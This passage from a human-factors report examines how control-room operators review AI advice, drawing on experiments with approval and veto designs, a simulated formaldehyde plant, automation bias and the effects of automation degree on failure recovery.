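The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment, and only 43% of them gave the right answer afterwards, not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright. Most of those who went wrong chose "medium" probability of guilt, so the wrong assessment mainly moved people from a correct judgement to an uncertain one. The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the AI's assessments, about 30% of each group correctly judged all three cases that the AI had got wrong.

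The participants were lay people with no new evidence to consult when the AI contradicted them. Operators can check their instruments, so a control room interface could keep their first judgement on the screen next to the AI output and, where the two differ, highlight the reading that would settle the disagreement. Agudo and colleagues go further and propose that the person decide, the AI offer a second opinion, and a third party resolve disagreements. In a control room, the supervisor could be the third party, if there is time to talk.

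### What silence means

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of automation levels, which runs from no computer assistance to full autonomy. The three levels that matter most for reviewing an action differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Proposes an action and waits | "No", and the process keeps moving |
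| Veto | Announces an action and carries it out when a countdown ends | "Yes", even if the operator never saw it |
| Supervision | Acts, then informs the operator | Nothing, because the action has already happened |

Researchers call approval *management by consent*. *Management by exception* covers arrangements in which the system proceeds unless somebody intervenes.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred automation that needs their consent before it acts, usually because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards letting the automation act by itself when workload was high, time was short, or the task was less critical. Many also reported that overriding automation was too easy, too difficult, or both on different occasions.

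But consent is only useful if the person understands the proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either between goals in the instruction or in how the aircraft's automation would carry it out. Pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

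An approval screen should list everything that will change. Opening standby cooling, for example, might also reduce the flow to another vessel, and an operator who sees only "Open standby cooling" on the button has not meaningfully consented to that reduction.

Vetoes and supervision depend on noticing trouble early enough. Dekker and Woods studied this with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, who worked through incidents in an imagined future system where aircraft chose their own routes. Early intervention was hard to justify because there was little evidence of a problem, but waiting meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse. A computer that flags exceptions doesn't remove this dilemma, because its threshold will usually make it flag them too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors couldn't tell how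 their actions would interfere with the automatic ones and often let problems escalate.

### Degrees of automation in nuclear simulators

Staff at the US nuclear regulator expect new reactors to be highly automated (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*), so the choice of when advice appears and how it is accepted will matter more. In the most recent simulation, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*) compared several degrees of automation in a steam-generator control task. The seventh, "consensual operation", which relies on approval, and the eighth, "high automation", which is close to full automation, had the best combined effectiveness.

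This suggests that a control room can keep an approval step without losing much performance. The evidence is weaker for approving AI diagnoses, because controlling a steam generator is a fairly well-defined job, and a comparison of overall effectiveness can't show how well operators reject wrong proposals unless the trials include enough of them.

In another nuclear experiment, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, students followed an emergency procedure with automation that worked either by consent or by exception. They felt less hurried with consent, rating time demand at 19 out of 100 rather than 28. With exception, they reacted faster to a secondary task, in 10.1 seconds rather than 12.5. Overall workload did not differ significantly. Approving each step may have let students set the pace but left them less attention for other things.

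More automation can also leave operators less prepared to take over. Tao found that highly automated emergency procedures improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people using the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. Automation bias appeared at every degree of automation tested, so operators still need to verify outputs when a lower degree is chosen.

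### Confirming and rejecting

Many interfaces require users to confirm important actions. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, describes an imaginary nuclear control room where the operator starts an emergency shutdown with a large red button and then has to press CONFIRM on a separate panel. The second button prevents an accidental shutdown, which would cost millions of pounds.

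A confirmation of this kind protects against slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but much less against mistaken beliefs. An operator who wrongly thinks the thermometer is faulty will still think so when an "Are you sure?" box appears.

Repetition weakens the confirmation box further. If a box follows every acceptance in the routine case, "yes" is the right response for 95 outputs in 100, and operators soon click it automatically as part of accepting. This is habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A box that appears only on 20 well-chosen outputs, four of them wrong, is seen less often and is needed one time in five.

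Requiring a written reason slows people down, but operators in a hurry can type "agree" or pick the first item in a menu. A question they can answer only by looking at the readings works better. Before accepting the faulty-thermometer diagnosis, for example, the operator could have to enter the reading on the safety system's thermometers. That takes perhaps five seconds, and an operator typing "180" under a line that reads "wrong if above 175 °C" would find the problem hard to miss. The interface must not fill in the number itself, or the operator could click to accept the diagnosis without checking the reading.

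Rejection should take no more effort than acceptance. In RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, an official who agrees with a rating can confirm it, but a second person must validate any change. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may not be the main reason officials disagree so rarely, since they probably don't know how few of these prisoners reoffend, but it is unlikely to encourage disagreement.

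In a control room, accepting and rejecting an output take equal effort when the two buttons are the same size, are in the same area, and need the same number of clicks. If engineers want to know why an operator rejected an output, they can ask after the shift. Besides accepted and rejected, the log needs a third category for outputs that nobody looked at. Recording those as accepted would make the AI seem more trusted, and perhaps more accurate, than it is.

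### The choices in the five-minute case

In the urgent case, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute and the operator has two minutes to review the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the operator takes 40 seconds to look over the reactor screen and reach a judgement, then 17 seconds to read the redesigned AI output and check its readings. That comes to 57 seconds, so there is enough time to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the AI output. At about 2.5 °C a minute, there is no longer enough time. At 3 °C a minute, the operator has only 20 seconds for review, so the AI output has to appear at once, with the failed prediction about the safety thermometers already marked.

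The interface could make that switch automatically, based on the measured rate of rise. It should also reveal the output after 40 seconds if the operator hasn't answered, because a busy operator may ignore the question. A narrower question also helps, because the operator can answer "Is the reactor really heating up?" with a glance at the safety thermometers and one tap, without the full diagnosis that "What is wrong?" requires.

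Acceptance is trickier because the AI recommends doing nothing. Under an approval rule, an operator who never responds has not approved the diagnosis, but the standby cooling line stays shut and the reactor trips, just as if the operator had approved it.

A veto with the opposite default would separate them. Ordinary software, independent of the AI, could announce that it will open the standby line unless the operator cancels. The line takes a minute to open and another minute and a half to take effect, which leaves two and a half minutes for the countdown at 2 °C a minute, but only 50 seconds at 3 °C a minute. To cancel, the operator would have to accept the diagnosis and enter the safety thermometer reading.

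With the costs used earlier, 100 units for a shutdown and 20 for needless cooling, this default is worthwhile if the chance that the reactor is overheating is more than one in six. An operator who is away from the desk may lose a batch if the thermometer has in fact failed. The visible countdown also adds time pressure, which moved people closer to the AI's answer in the pathology experiment. This is a reason to show the safety thermometer readings in the countdown message, where the operator will be looking.

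## Fitting AI advice together with procedures and alarms

An AI output is rarely the only guidance an operator has. In the urgent case, the invented plant would have a written procedure for the high-temperature alarm, and one of its first steps would probably be to open the standby cooling line. The AI recommends doing nothing, and a supervisor who remembers last year's thermometer faults might agree with it. The operator has two minutes to decide whether to follow the procedure or the AI's recommendation.

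Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose there are two possible causes, and the AI and the procedure each point to the right one 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree. If engineers built the AI from the procedure, and both depend on the same thermometer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and may be right only 90% of the time when they agree.

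AI advice adds another source of information to control rooms where displays, alarms and procedures may already fit together badly. Control rooms had this problem long before AI. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) points to two accidents. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, overlapping displays obscured critical alarms, and the procedures for filling the tanks lacked detail. At BP's Texas City refinery, the problems included outdated procedures and frequent false alarms.

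### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The same paper sets out one of the few experiments to test these sources in combination. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, each ran a simulated plant. It makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. One screen showed the whole plant, a second showed whichever section the participant opened, and a third held the alarm list and other support. The support differed between four groups of 23:

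| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, everyone faced three faults, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

- *Pressure control fails in the methanol tank.* As the pump draws methanol out, nitrogen has to flow in to take its place. The automatic control stops supplying enough, so the participant has to set the nitrogen valve by hand. If the pressure falls too far, air can get into the tank, or the tank can collapse inwards.
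- *The main nitrogen supply fails.* The participant has to switch to a backup, which is slow to start, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- *Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section.* The manual control doesn't work either, so the participant has to call the supervisor, who sends someone to repair it. Until then, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood.

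Each group had one more kind of support than the group before it, so comparing neighbouring groups shows what each addition did. But the faults always came in the same order, so participants met the third and hardest fault when they were most tired and most practised.

### How the AI produced its advice

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe an AI they built around a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. They calculated many of the probabilities from physical equations, such as the one that gives the pressure of a gas from its quantity and volume. They then added the operator's possible decisions and the cost of each outcome, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. The model predicts the state of the tank in one-minute steps, up to ten minutes ahead.

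To detect a fault, the network looks for readings that don't belong together:

*conflict = log [ P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all the readings together) ]*

A positive conflict value means that the readings occur together less often than they would by chance. In an invented example, the automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 6% of the time, usually because somebody has reduced it by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 5.7% of the time, but they coincide only 1% of the time. The conflict is therefore log(5.7/1), or about 1.7, and the network flags a possible fault.

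Next, the network looks for a fault that would explain the combination. Suppose the automatic control fails 1% of the time, nearly always with low flow while the control is on. The failure, the low flow and the control being on then occur together 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.057% if they were unrelated. The conflict falls to about −2.8, and the control failure becomes the diagnosis.

The network then chooses the action with the best expected outcome, much as Vista-II did for the space shuttle. For the first fault, it recommends switching the valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. It can give only a range because it sorts every quantity into intervals. A second program picks an exact value, 5.6. It learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, which settings bring the process back to its target. The operator sees the exact value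 only if it lies within the network's range, and otherwise sees the range.

This settles a disagreement between two models in favour of the one engineers can inspect, before the operator sees it. The operator might still want to know about the disagreement, because a range in place of the usual number means the two models disagree about the plant.

The advice can also change while somebody is reading it. In the second fault, the network cannot at first distinguish a failed control from a failed supply. It diagnoses a fault in the control valve, checks again ten seconds later, and changes its diagnosis when the low flow persists. By then, a quick operator could already be acting on the first diagnosis.

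For the third fault, Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged that modeling the whole process was infeasible, so they built a smaller model for that fault alone. The AI was therefore prepared for everything the participants faced, and no group received deliberately wrong advice. The experiment can show how well people use good advice alongside other sources, but not whether they would catch a bad diagnosis.

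### Faster work, but no fewer failures

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the main performance results, covering 87 of the 92 participants. Alarm priorities made the most difference in the alarm flood, where people with coloured alarms failed less often than people with white ones and kept the reactor under control for longer. Priorities changed little in the two easier faults, which had few alarms to choose from.

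Participants also noticed the missing priorities. In ratings that Amazu and colleagues collected from 84 participants, the group with white alarms rated the help it got in telling alarms apart at 2.2 for the third fault, while the next group rated it at 4.1.

Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had less effect. It sped up the response to the first fault and led to fewer very good and fewer poor performances in the second. In the alarm flood, it made no measurable difference to the outcome.

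The AI had the largest effect on speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give average times for 21 people with on-screen procedures alone and 21 who also had the AI, counted from the start of the fault:

| Fault and step | Procedures only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first switch to manual | 4 min 36 s | 1 min 47 s |
| 1: last valve adjustment | 5 min 39 s | 4 min 19 s |
| 2: first switch to manual | 4 min 27 s | 1 min 3 s |
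| 2: change to the backup supply | 6 min 1 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 3: first switch to manual | 3 min 10 s | 1 min 57 s |

The differences in the last valve adjustment and in the third fault could be due to chance. The other differences are large and statistically clear. In the first two faults, people with the AI also restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms.

Some of this gain probably came from earlier warning, since the AI could detect a fault before any alarm sounded. An earlier alarm without advice might have saved part of the same time, but no group was tested with one. That comparison would help a plant choose between better fault detection and a full advice system.

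The AI did not significantly change the share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control for any of the three faults. In the alarm flood, the only clear difference between the two groups was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues made 34 comparisons between these groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

For the third fault, Amazu and colleagues define "response time" as how long the participant kept the reactor's temperature from spiking, so a longer time is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average response time of 11 minutes 20 seconds with the AI and 13 minutes 8 seconds without it. If both papers used the same measure, the AI group did slightly worse, though this difference too could be due to chance.

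Very precise advice was also hard to follow in the alarm flood. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that the AI group's settings became less accurate in the flood and that the group reported a higher workload. The reactor needed frequent, abrupt changes in cooling, so the recommended value kept changing while participants were also handling alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the automation make such adjustments once the operator has approved, or letting the operator control the process without following the advice exactly. A recommended range that stayed valid for a minute or two might also be easier to follow than a value that changes continually.

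### Less effort, and perhaps less awareness

The AI had less effect on workload than on speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared questionnaires from 23 people who worked without the AI and 25 who worked with it. Both groups reported about the same overall workload, although people with the AI reported less frustration.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed physical measurements from 41 people. Pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were 5–9% smaller with the AI during critical alarms, after correcting for their size beforehand. Heart rate, skin response and skin temperature showed no significant difference. An earlier analysis of 31 people had found a borderline reduction in heart rate, but it did not correct for differences between individuals.

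The pupil result fits the idea that the AI made the work easier, but pupils also respond to brightness, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screen. Lower effort could also mean that people had stopped trying to work out what was wrong.

Two measures of situation awareness bear on that possibility, but their results differ. The two groups rated their own awareness similarly after each fault, but people with the AI scored lower on questions researchers asked during the fault. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the participants with the AI relied on it too heavily, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

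That explanation is plausible, but the two groups were asked different live questions. According to Amazu and colleagues, people without the AI had to say which alarm needed attention first and why, while people with it were asked what its advice was about. The AI group could also get its first question in the second minute, while the other group usually got theirs around the sixth, when there was more to notice. The researchers who scored the replies knew which group each reply came from. The lower scores are a warning sign, but they don't establish that the AI reduced awareness.

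Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose with the AI, but their results show that it fell. They also found that participants who acknowledged the AI's advice more often had higher awareness scores. But some of the questions for the AI group were about the advice, so people who had read it would naturally score better. It would be fairer to ask both groups the same question at the same moment, such as which reading will leave its normal range next.

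### Two sets of instructions for one fault

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) collects the experimenters' observations of what went wrong. These observations explain more about combining sources than the averages do.

Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion immediately. Others followed it but skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Amazu and colleagues see this as a sensible role for the AI, as a supplement when the usual methods take too long. But these participants then relied on the AI when they had the least time to check it.

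Participants who tried to follow the AI and the procedure together sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Often there was no real conflict, because the AI's steps were a shortened version of the procedure. For example, the procedure for low tank pressure began with two troubleshooting steps, but the AI had already diagnosed the fault and went straight to the control action. Its list therefore started with the procedure's third step. The AI might also give an exact value where the procedure gave a range, and both could be correct.

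A real conflict would need a different response, because one of the two actions would be wrong. Participants who had learned to dismiss apparent conflicts might ignore a real one, and those who stopped using the AI at the first sign of conflict might miss a correct warning.

Participants also abandoned actions that were working because they couldn't tell whether a step had taken effect. They moved on to other procedures, sometimes incorrect ones. Some of the written steps included a wait but gave no duration. Operators could easily make the same mistake in the invented plant, where the standby cooling line takes 90 seconds to take effect after it opens. At 2 °C a minute, the temperature would rise another 3 °C in that time, and an operator who didn't expect this might conclude that the line had failed.

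The supervisor's guidance was no more effective. Some participants never made the call that the third fault required. The supervisor advised participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none did, apparently because a single spoken instruction was too easy to set aside while new alarms kept arriving.

Other errors came from the layout. Participants often forgot to press the AI's acknowledgement button, which turned from purple to white when they accepted a suggestion. One participant accidentally shut down the whole plant while trying to close a diagram, because the "Close" and "Emergency Shutdown" buttons were both blue. The designers had already changed the shutdown button's colour once, after an earlier participant pressed it by mistake.

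Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions at first and letting operators ask for them if they can't solve the problem themselves. This would protect the operator's own judgement, for the same reasons as answering before seeing advice. But operators would also lose the head start the AI gives them, which may account for much of its benefit in this experiment. The interface could preserve that head start by announcing the suspected fault and its readings at once, and holding back the recommended steps until the operator has looked.

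### From students to operators

Most of the participants were students, and on average they rated their familiarity with control rooms at two out of five, so their times are a poor guide to how fast trained operators would be. The comparison between groups may still hold if the AI spares operators the same searching it spares students, but operators who already know the likely fault would have less searching to do anyway.

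Abbas and colleagues found mixed evidence on how experience relates to reliance on AI. Among six people in the AI group whom they studied closely, the one who relied on the procedures had the most industrial experience, and the one who relied on the AI alone had the least. But across all participants, those more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more and rate its help more highly. Six people are too few to settle the matter, and industrial experience is different from familiarity with control rooms. In the earlier pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell as experience rose.

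The layout errors are the most likely to carry over to experienced operators, who can also press the wrong one of two similar buttons, particularly on a screen that has just changed. Confusion over the shortened procedure may be less of a problem, because an operator who knows the full version can recognise what the AI left out. But an operator who has practised a procedure for years may follow it from habit even when the AI has found a good reason not to.

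The students also each worked alone at a desk, so the experiment can't show how a crew would resolve a disagreement over the AI's advice, or how long that would take. In a nuclear crew, an AI that advised only one operator could put that operator at odds with the supervisor, who works from the procedure. The supervisor would need to see the same advice at the same time.

### Other ways to join advice to procedures

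Nuclear engineers have looked for ways to keep AI advice from becoming a second set of instructions alongside the plant's procedures. A computer-based procedure shows the steps on a screen and can display the relevant reading beside each one. An AI can then help the operator choose a procedure instead of writing its own. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced both errors and decision time by about 25%.

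This arrangement gives the operator a single list of steps that plant staff have already tested. The risk is now that the AI picks the wrong procedure. Every later step would then fit the wrong diagnosis, and the lack of conflict would mislead the operator. The interface therefore has to show the conditions for starting the procedure alongside their current readings, as Cho and Lee's Korean design does.

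Other systems reduce the number of tasks the operator must perform. Kang and Lee developed an emergency guidance system that monitors the plant for the operator and presents only the most relevant tasks. Abbas and colleagues report that it cut the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. Its fixed rules make it predictable but less able to cope with uncertain situations. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that neither this study nor Hsieh's measured situation awareness. This is a serious gap because an operator who performs only one task in twenty may know much less about the plant when the system fails.

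A system can also wait for the operator to act and then check the action. Abbas and colleagues describe earlier nuclear work on "operation validation" and propose that their own AI could do the same and warn of the action's likely consequences. The operator would get no competing instructions and see a message only when something looked wrong. But the warning would come late, and it couldn't help an operator who did nothing, which is the mistake to prevent in the urgent case.

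Simulation could give grid operators a different kind of check. In principle, the grid assistant eGridGPT could use its simulations to test a recommendation before anyone acts on it. If the assistant recommended switching off a line and the simulation showed that this would overload another, the interface could display that result beside the recommendation or withhold the recommendation. A power-flow simulation would not reveal every conflict, though. If a maintenance crew is working on the second line under a written safety instruction, the operator needs to see that instruction too.

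Staff have more time to check the AI's answer against the rules when they review requests for planned outages, the subject of the California grid operator's pilot. They can compare the two line by line and ask a colleague about any difference. During a disturbance, the interface has to do most of the comparison for them.

### Combining the sources on one screen

The formaldehyde experiment suggests several rules for doing this, although it didn't test them.

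The operator should have one current instruction, and the procedure is the best place for it because it is complete and the crew has practised it. The AI's advice can appear at the step it concerns. For the methanol tank, for example, the AI could mark the two troubleshooting steps as "done by AI", show the readings it used, and put its value of 5.6 beside the procedure's range. Operators would see that the AI had shortened the procedure, and they could do those steps themselves. They would also be less likely to skip a crucial step, because the whole list would still be there.

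This works only if the sources present information consistently. Amazu and colleagues recommend identical names on the displays and in the procedures, the same number of decimal places, and exact waiting times. They also suggest that double-clicking an alarm should open its procedure. These modest changes remove apparent conflicts, so the operator only has to resolve real ones.

A real disagreement should be visible, with the reading that would settle it. In the urgent case, the screen could show:

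- **Procedure:** open standby cooling line.
- **AI:** no action; main thermometer faulty.
- **To decide:** safety thermometers. Level near 170 °C supports the AI. Now 180 °C and rising.

Ordinary software can detect this disagreement by comparing the two actions, without determining which is right. It should ignore differences in wording or order. It should also copy the safety thermometers' reading directly, as on the redesigned reactor screen.

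The crew also needs a fallback for disagreements that nobody can settle in time. Suppose the AI and the procedure each choose the right one of two actions 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 9.5% of the time, and each will be right in half of those cases. Always following the procedure in those cases would avoid no more mistakes than tossing a coin, so the decision has to depend on how bad each mistake would be. With the figures used earlier, opening the standby line is worthwhile if the chance of overheating is more than one in six. An even chance is well above that, so the fallback should be to open it. For another alarm, the safer fallback might be to wait or to call the supervisor. Engineers can work out the fallback for each alarm in advance and write it into the procedure.

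The screen should also show the supervisor's instructions, so that the operator doesn't have to remember them from a phone call. If the supervisor tells an operator to focus on the reactor, the interface could display "Priority: reactor temperature" above the alarm list and move the reactor's alarms to the top. The other alarms should stay visible, since the supervisor may be wrong or the situation may change.

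After each action, the screen should show what to expect and when. For the standby line, it could read "Temperature may rise 3 °C more; should level off within 90 seconds." This keeps the operator from abandoning an action that is working. It also helps the crew check the diagnosis, because if the temperature is still rising after 90 seconds, either the cooling line has failed or the crew has misunderstood the problem.

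The interface can record most operator responses to AI advice without requiring extra clicks. If an operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual after the AI recommends it, the system can log the action. A separate acknowledgement button adds a task that doesn't help run the plant, and participants forgot to use it. The log should not list the AI's advice as the cause of the action, because the operator may have been following the procedure.

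Abbas and colleagues suggest using such logs to detect when an operator is struggling. They trained a model on readings, alarms and participants' actions, and it predicted with 95.8% accuracy who would fail in the alarm flood, often well before the failure. A supervisor could use that warning to step in. But they have not yet tested the model live, and they recognise that reporting an operator's state to a supervisor raises ethical questions. A false warning during an emergency would also give the crew one more message to review.

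The procedure has to remain usable without the AI. If the AI stops updating, the interface should remove its advice from the steps and display "No AI advice", because an old value looks exactly like a current one. Crews can practise working without the AI in the simulator, along with handling disagreements in which the AI is right and others in which the procedure is right. If the same side is right in every exercise, operators will learn either to ignore the AI or to stop checking it.

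## Staying thorough when the AI is usually right

In normal operation the AI is nearly always right, so an operator who skips a check usually accepts a correct output anyway. In the invented plant's routine case, 95 of every 100 AI outputs are correct, and an operator who stopped checking altogether would have about an even chance of getting through the next 13 without accepting a wrong one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the same would be true of the next 69.

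Manzey and colleagues describe how a run of correct advice can lead people to check an aid less and less. Correct advice builds trust, and people who trust an aid check it less, which saves time and causes no visible problems while the aid keeps working. A failure lowers trust and leads people to check more, and they expected this effect to be stronger.

### Why checking fades

*Complacency* means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. An operator who accepts the faulty-thermometer diagnosis without opening the cooling display is complacent. Automation bias also covers an operator who opens the display, sees the low water flow and accepts the diagnosis anyway.

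Operators can also fail to check outputs they meant to check because their attention has lapsed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dull work. People who watch a system in real time see little happen, and their attention drifts. People who review a large batch of outputs afterwards always have something to do, but the work is repetitive. In a control room, waiting for an alert is the first kind of work, and reviewing 100 log summaries and forecasts is the second.

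Rare errors are harder to catch even for a reviewer who never tires. Every reviewer needs some threshold of suspicion for rejecting an output, and the threshold with the lowest total cost depends on how common errors are. In signal detection theory, the best response bias is:

*c = ln[(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)] ÷ d′*

If half of all outputs were wrong, and missed errors and needless rejections were equally harmful, the best decision criterion (*c*) for a reviewer with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.7 would be 0, and the reviewer would catch 80% of the errors. With one output in 20 wrong, the best *c* is about 1.7, and the same reviewer would catch only 18%. If, at that lower error rate, a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, the best *c* drops to 0.4 and the reviewer catches 68%.

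An operator who becomes more willing to accept AI outputs during a month without errors may be adjusting sensibly to how rare errors are. The adjustment becomes dangerous when the operator forgets how serious a missed error would be, which is easy to do after such a month.

### Looking and still accepting

If a log records only "accepted", nobody can tell from it whether the operator failed to look or looked and accepted anyway. Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments that could distinguish these cases. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which automatically controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an alarm came on and an aid named the fault. The student then had to order the right repair, while also logging carbon dioxide readings and responding to a signal on the screen.

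The screen hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the computer could record everything each student looked at before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or rule out each fault. Simple faults needed two readings, while the hardest also required the student to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

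In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

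The students with the aid kept checking while it was right, looking at about 93% of the readings they needed. Over time they dropped only the readings that were useful but not essential, a reasonable way to save effort. They were less thorough when checking was laborious, particularly if their aid would also carry out the repair. Students with that kind of aid tended to skip the interventions that would have distinguished two similar faults.

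Most of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated version of the aid. To find out what they had noticed, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis and asked what the readings had been.

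| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students given a wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Followed it | 18 | 11 |
| – without checking all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| – after checking all the necessary readings | 11 | 5 |

In the second experiment, five students accepted the aid's diagnosis after checking everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence and still accepted the diagnosis. By contrast, 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall the readings they had checked.

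Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It limits how much an interface can achieve through easier access to evidence. Of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis across both experiments, 16 had already opened the readings, so making them easier to open might have helped only the other 13.

Those 16 needed something to make them notice the contradiction. Marking the AI's failed prediction, or making the operator type in the safety thermometers' reading, addresses this more directly than adding another graph, although the experiments tested neither. An operator could still learn to copy the number without comparing it with anything.

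### Meeting an error in training

The aid gave half the students in the second experiment a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis later, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The students who had seen the early error looked at 97% of the necessary readings between the two errors, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take measurably longer to respond.

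Their trust in the aid fell sharply after its first failure and recovered slowly as it gave 20 correct diagnoses. They kept checking it thoroughly even as their trust recovered. A plant that surveyed its operators about trust would have missed this, because the trust people reported no longer matched how thoroughly they checked the aid.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that longer runs of good advice are always worse. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed its wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the longer run lasted only two hours, and operators may work with an AI for months between errors.

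Two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, used much the same task. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. People who had never experienced a failure, for example in training, were again more likely to accept diagnoses without proper checks. The wide gap between the two results is a good reason not to assume that any of these percentages would apply in a control room.

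Telling people about errors may also help, though probably less than experiencing one. All the students in the first experiment had heard that the aid could be wrong, yet 43% of those who used it still followed the wrong diagnosis. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of instruction on people choosing job applicants with an AI's help. Information about possible system errors led them to check more, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not. A banner that reads "You are responsible for verifying this output" may therefore not make operators more thorough.

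Simulator training for the invented plant should therefore include a few AI outputs that are wrong in believable ways, and the trainer should afterwards show the operator which reading showed that each one was wrong. Too many errors in an exercise could teach operators to reject the AI's outputs out of habit. Nobody in these experiments had to stay thorough for longer than an afternoon, so a plant would have to find out how often to repeat the training.

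### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people check less when an aid does more for them, an AI that does less might be safer. *Degree of automation* is the usual term for how much of the work an aid takes over. It rises when the aid does more of any one step, or when it takes on later steps in the sequence from gathering information to diagnosis, recommendation and action.

The best-known account of the risk is the *lumberjack* model, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the meta-analysis behind it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and reported less workload while the automation worked, but they performed worse and had lower situation awareness when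 it failed.

The degree of automation correlated moderately with all three measures. The average rank correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The last two were most likely to suffer when an aid went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. In the invented plant, an aid would do this by going from "main thermometer faulty" to "no action needed".

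Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the model rests mostly on experiments with students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. According to their table, only one of the four measured how well people coped after the automation failed. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference to how well they coped.

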